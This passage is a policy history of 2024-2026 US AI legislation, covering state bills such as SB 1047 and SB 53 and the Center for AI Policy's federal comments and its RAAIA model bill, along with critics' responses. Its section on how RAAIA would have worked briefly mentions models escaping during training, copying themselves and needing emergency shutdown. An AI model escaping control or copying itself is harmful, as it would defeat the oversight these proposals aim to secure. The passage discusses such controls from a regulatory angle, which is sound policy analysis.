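Most state lawmakers working on AI that winter focused on how people use it. Connecticut's SB 2 dates from 7 February, the same day as SB 1047, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The bill would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, and would have banned the spread of certain synthetic images, according to the law firm Steptoe (2024). Its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, organised a bipartisan study group of lawmakers from many states, as MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Vision* describes, so the bill had a good chance of becoming a template for other states.

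Utah's AI Policy Act, which Governor Spencer Cox signed in March, was narrower. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), its main rule requires generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they are synthetic.

If a bank used a small statistical model to score loan applications, Connecticut's bill would apply regardless of the model's size, because the model affects who gets credit. SB 1047 would not cover it. The San Francisco company's trillion-parameter model raises a different concern while it is still on the company's servers and no customer has used it. Utah's disclosure rule and a duty to protect consumers from discrimination would not yet apply, but a spy could already steal the weights, which is the kind of situation SB 1047 was written for.

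A regulator can compare the bank's approval rates for different groups of applicants, but has no comparable record of AI catastrophes. SB 1047 therefore had to rely on tests and on judgments about "unreasonable risk", which is why its critics found it so vague. Rules on how AI is used also apply to thousands of ordinary businesses, whereas SB 1047 would at first have applied to a few very rich ones.

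Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 on 24 April, but the bill died in May after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in Fortune. Lamont did not want "50 states each doing their own thing". Concern about a patchwork of state laws therefore stopped a bill regulating uses of AI before that concern was tested on a bill about frontier models. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, also in May.

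### The veto and its aftermath

California's legislature passed an amended SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. The votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to an encyclopedia entry under the bill's later title, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

CAIP's first known statement on the bill, *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047*, came only on 3 September 2024. In it, CAIP, Public Citizen and three other groups urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign what they called a "remarkably light-touch piece of legislation". They argued that the bill targeted companies spending over $100 million on training, and that its shutdown requirement would not deter people from using open-source models. "Light-touch" was a fair description from CAIP's position, since the bill relied on self-certification and CAIP had begun by asking for a federal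 stop button.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, which is essentially the argument for regulating uses of AI rather than models. The Center for AI Policy condemned the veto the next day, and the Future of Life Institute published a response titled *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*. Newsom did not oppose AI laws in general. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 18 that California enacted in 2024, on subjects such as digital likenesses and AI in schools.

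Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener tried to put those recommendations into law with his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that year. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and developers do not have to make a safety determination before training.

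A federal law could still override state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, so a general override would have to come from Congress. After drafting the Great American AI Act, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in 2026. According to Transformer, it would let the federal government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have needed a court order to do this.

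## CAIP's own proposals

In the first months of 2024, CAIP sent comments to three federal bodies that had asked for public advice, one on chips, one on jobs and one on open weights. Its website summarises all three, but it is unknown whether Kraus wrote about them in the newsletter. With RAAIA, released on 9 April, CAIP tried to regulate all advanced AI development in a single law.

### Comments to federal agencies

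The comment on chips went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the restrictions on 17 October 2023 and asked the public what it should do next. Henshall reported in *What to Know About the U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports* (2023) that one of its questions was whether it should also limit the computing capacity that cloud companies sell to Chinese firms.

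CAIP filed its answer in January and posted a summary on 20 February. In *Comment on the Revised 2023 AI Hardware Export Controls* (2024), the Center for AI Policy supported the new rules and singled out their method for deciding which chips need an export licence. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its A100 chip and sold the result in China as the A800. The 2023 rules dropped the test of connection speed. They score a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in each number it works on, and a score of 4,800 is enough to bring it under control. The A800 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

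312 × 16 = 4,992.

Nvidia now needed a licence to sell the A800 to China. CAIP complained that the old rules still allowed some cutting-edge chips to go to China, and the A800 is a good example.

The second comment, posted on 21 February, was further from CAIP's usual subject. A working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, had asked how the country could support people's careers as AI changes the job market. In *February 2024 NAIAC Comment on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2024), the Center for AI Policy offered what it called preliminary ideas for a coming report. It published *Report on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2024) on 24 April, arguing that AI was on course to automate many jobs because general-purpose systems could do a widening range of tasks and OpenAI's stated aim was AI that outperforms people at most work. It also cited figures showing that 71 percent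 of Americans were concerned and 63 percent wanted the government to act. Those figures are useful for persuading a congressional office, but they don't show how many jobs AI will replace. CAIP admitted that it was unsure of the exact effects.

The comment on open weights had the most to do with CAIP's plans for legislation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also part of the Commerce Department, had to report to the president on dual-use models with widely available weights. On 26 February, NTIA (2024) opened a 30-day comment period. CAIP posted its summary on 29 March, two days after the period closed. *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better methods of monitoring AI and forecasting when highly capable models might arrive, and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The second recommendation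 depends on the first, because a government can do little about a dangerous model if it learns of the danger only after the weights are public.

In July, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models for risks but not to restrict the weights of systems then available. This was roughly half of what CAIP had asked for. CAIP had wanted restrictions on high-risk models, which may not have existed yet, so the two disagreed mainly over whether to have a restriction ready before such a model appeared.

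### A draft in March?

CAIP announced RAAIA in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a press release of 9 April. But its web page for the bill, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), is dated 11 March. On that day Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, published an action plan on the dangers of advanced AI. The State Department had commissioned the plan in November 2022, and Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people for it, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the plan's proposals, which ranged from export controls to a new federal regulator and treaties to create an international one.

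CAIP wrote on the March page that RAAIA corresponded to the fourth "line of effort" in Gladstone's 284-page plan, the part about putting safeguards into law. CAIP praised the plan as a whole without endorsing every suggestion.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) dates its model legislation to 9 April in its publications list, but this is weak evidence for the date of the text, since an organisation can replace the text on a web page without changing the date. The AI Industry Foundation held an event on 2 April about the AI bill "at the core of the Gladstone AI report", which suggests that a draft was already available. CAIP most likely released a version alongside Gladstone's plan in March and formally launched it four weeks later. It is unknown whether the wording changed in between.

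### How RAAIA would have worked

A day after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published the most detailed public account of the bill, *RTFB* (Zvi, 2024), which goes through it section by section.

RAAIA would have created a federal agency called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its administrator with Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked for a leading AI developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could hire faster than usual and pay above normal federal rates.

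The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10²⁴ operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | 10²⁴ operations or more, without meeting the test for a higher tier | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High concern | Any ability that could pose a major security risk, or abilities at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
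| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The first threshold was 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the figure in EO 14110 and SB 1047. Llama 2 would have fallen just under it, while GPT-4 was probably about twenty times over. A developer that crossed it only had to register and test its model. To register, the developer would tell the agency who was training the model and where, its purpose, and the most computation it would use. If the model then scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, the developer had to stop training and report it as a high-concern system. The operation count was therefore an easily applied first filter, and which developers needed permits depended on the test results. Zvi thought the threshold too low, and found it odd that developers also had to give the model's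 final benchmark scores when registering, before training had begun.

A high-concern system would need four separate permits, for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit would be specific, so a company would have to apply again if it substantially expanded its computing cluster, added features to a model beyond those in its training permit, or offered the model to a substantially different group of users. A grandfather clause would exempt existing systems.

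The agency would score each application. For a training permit, it would consider how capable the developer intended the model to be, why the developer thought that level was safe, and whether the developer had a theory predicting how the model's abilities would develop. The developer would also need a plan in case the predictions were wrong, up to a complete halt, and protection against the model escaping during training. For deployment, the agency would consider, among other things, whether the model was "robustly aligned" (would reliably behave as intended), whether the developer could trace misuse and shut the model down, and whether the model could copy itself or help with biological weapons. The agency could also require outside audits or liability insurance.

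Three officials, chosen at random from the bill's pool of "AI Judges", would decide each permit application within 60 days, with help from technical experts. They could attach conditions or ask for revisions. A developer could appeal to a fixed board, which could reconsider the case from the start, and then to the courts. A company that applied for its four permits one after another would wait eight months if each decision took the full 60 days, though it could presumably submit some applications together.

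The bill also included a register of high-performance AI chips to help detect companies training models without a permit. A large training run needs thousands of these chips, so the agency could in principle notice where they were accumulating. According to Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported a single covered chip without the right form would commit a crime.

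The bill's civil liability rules were very broad. Victims could sue a developer without proving fault, and could recover the full amount from any one of several responsible companies. Courts could add punitive damages. The rules made an exception for honest errors, but a developer could not excuse itself on the grounds that the model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour.

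The criminal penalties were aimed mostly at people who knowingly broke the rules. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit, lying in an application or defying an emergency order could bring 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit was only a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. Zvi disliked this because it made skipping the application much less risky than applying and ignoring a refusal.

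In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or stop all frontier AI work. A declaration could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. The administrator also had emergency powers, and how long they could last became one of the points in dispute.

### The critics

Zvi called RAAIA "forceful, flawed and thoughtful". He supported monitoring chips and large training runs, requiring permits for dangerous systems and giving the president a way to stop AI work in an emergency. His main worry was how much discretion the government would have. Because an applicant's score depended partly on its "reputation", a company could follow every written rule and still not get a permit, and he could imagine the government using this against Elon Musk or against newcomers in general. He wanted more fixed requirements and fewer points, though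 he recognised that a company determined to get round fixed rules can look for gaps in them.

Zvi was less patient with Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who had called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means requiring government permission to speak or publish, and American courts rarely allow it. Zvi replied that Cato raises this sort of alarm about most bills. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which would have been serious if a court had treated releasing a model as publishing.

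The bill seems written to survive constitutional challenges. Judges normally strike down an unconstitutional provision, but one clause told them to amend it so that it still reduced security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Zvi came to like this idea, though he conceded that American law does not normally let courts rewrite statutes.

Some commenters on his post criticized the drafting more harshly. One counted at least 50 measures that no federal law had tried before and compared the bill to a first attempt at baking without a recipe. Another asked where the diplomacy was, since a developer in a country without such an agency could build the same dangerous system.

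Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the bill in Reason, calling it "shocking in its authoritarianism" and its emergency powers dictatorial. Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor that the article was "deeply misleading" and contested three of its claims.

Chilson's first claim was that the agency would govern systems as harmless as weather forecasting. Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. The bill listed them, along with self-driving cars and search engines, among the uses that qualified for a fast-track form of less than two pages. The exemption therefore required some paperwork, but only for models large or capable enough to need a permit in the first place. Green-Lowe's account was much closer to the bill's text than Chilson's.

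Chilson's criticism was stronger on open source. He wrote that open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, but he argued only that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators had to treat them fairly, neither of which concerns identity checks. Under the bill, knowing customers' identities and limiting access to permit holders both counted towards a developer's score for a weights permit. Another clause required the agency to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model, and to make no automatic decisions. Chilson therefore overstated the requirement, but by Zvi's count an open-weight model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment however fairly the agency treated it. Zvi thought that was the right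 result for a truly dangerous model and wished the bill had stated it openly.

The third dispute was over how long the administrator could shut down the frontier AI industry without the president's approval. Chilson said six months. Green-Lowe said two, after which the powers would lapse unless the president approved. Zvi's notes on the emergency section include only the president's one-year limit, so they don't settle the dispute. A two-month limit would make the power much smaller, though still remarkable for an unelected official.

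Green-Lowe did not address several of Chilson's other charges, including those about the chip register and the attempts to limit oversight by Congress and the courts. The wording of the bill supports part of the last charge. Chilson claimed that RAAIA exempted the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress time to reject a new regulation before it takes effect. The bill let the administrator skip the waiting period for urgent security reasons, but Congress could still reject the rule afterwards. After a rejection, an agency normally can't reissue substantially the same rule, but the bill's next paragraph would have treated a rule as different if one important threshold or consequence had changed by 20 percent. Even Zvi, who defended most of the bill, wanted this provision removed.

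Chilson was also right that RAAIA made rules easier to tighten than to loosen. A court could set aside a stricter definition only on "clear and convincing evidence" that setting it aside was safe or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. CAIP presumably wanted such provisions because it thought one mistaken release could be irreversible. But the administrator could also make the mistake of being too strict, and the bill made that unusually hard to correct.

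### Why not NIST?

Zvi also showed the bill to an acquaintance who works in politics on other causes. This person found it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake. An existing agency would already have staff, offices and experience enforcing rules.

On 30 April, CAIP responded to two Senate documents on AI safety, a bill called the Future of AI Innovation Act and a framework by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King. In *US Senate Gets Ready to Pile More AI Responsibilities on NIST* (2024), CAIP welcomed their attention to weapons and critical infrastructure but criticised them for giving the work to NIST, the most obvious candidate. It called this counterproductive because NIST was committed to voluntary standards and had no interest in becoming a regulator.

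This is a fair argument about NIST. Much of the agency's influence comes from companies' willingness to work with it, as they were then doing in the consortium, and they might share less with an agency that could refuse them a permit. But the argument doesn't show that a new agency was needed, because Congress could have given BIS the power to issue permits. BIS, in the same department as NIST, already refused export licences and punished violations, and CAIP had praised its chip rules two months earlier.

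Later in 2024, a Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, proposed a similar compromise, with a new AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

### What came of the proposals

On the day RAAIA was released, Politico Pro, a news service for policy professionals, noted that the bill had no congressional sponsor, according to the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It still had none when Reason published Chilson's article, after California's Senate had passed SB 1047.

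CAIP then made more modest proposals. Its July 2024 action plan covered cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections, and its January 2025 plan replaced emergency preparedness with safety planning. *Model Legislation* (2025), a CAIP page, describes the policies in the 2025 plan as "bite-sized" and recommends them to offices that found the full bill too much. None of these policies would have required a company to get permission before training a model.

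The Center for AI Policy (2025) revived the full bill on 29 April 2025 as the Responsible AI Act (RAIA), which exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. At the price per operation implied by Akin's 2024 estimate, training at the old threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have cost a little over $1 million. A developer would therefore have had to spend several hundred times as much on training to have any duties under RAIA as under RAAIA.

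The procedure also changed, to the private audits that had become CAIP's main proposal. The government office that reviewed the audits, now called the Frontier AI Administration, could demand more safeguards before it issued a deployment permit. The emergency powers remained, with compensation for innocent parties who lost money because of them. These changes addressed some of the complaints about small developers and arbitrary scoring, but private auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine pay them.

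CAIP conceded that RAIA was ambitious by the standards of Congress in 2025, but called it "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. It offered to let congressional offices take any part of the bill without crediting CAIP, and within weeks it was running out of money.

At least one idea in RAAIA has since returned to Congress in a narrower form. *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require developers of advanced systems to build in a means of emergency shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it only after a serious incident, such as a loss of control, whereas RAAIA would have let the president act on the risk of one.
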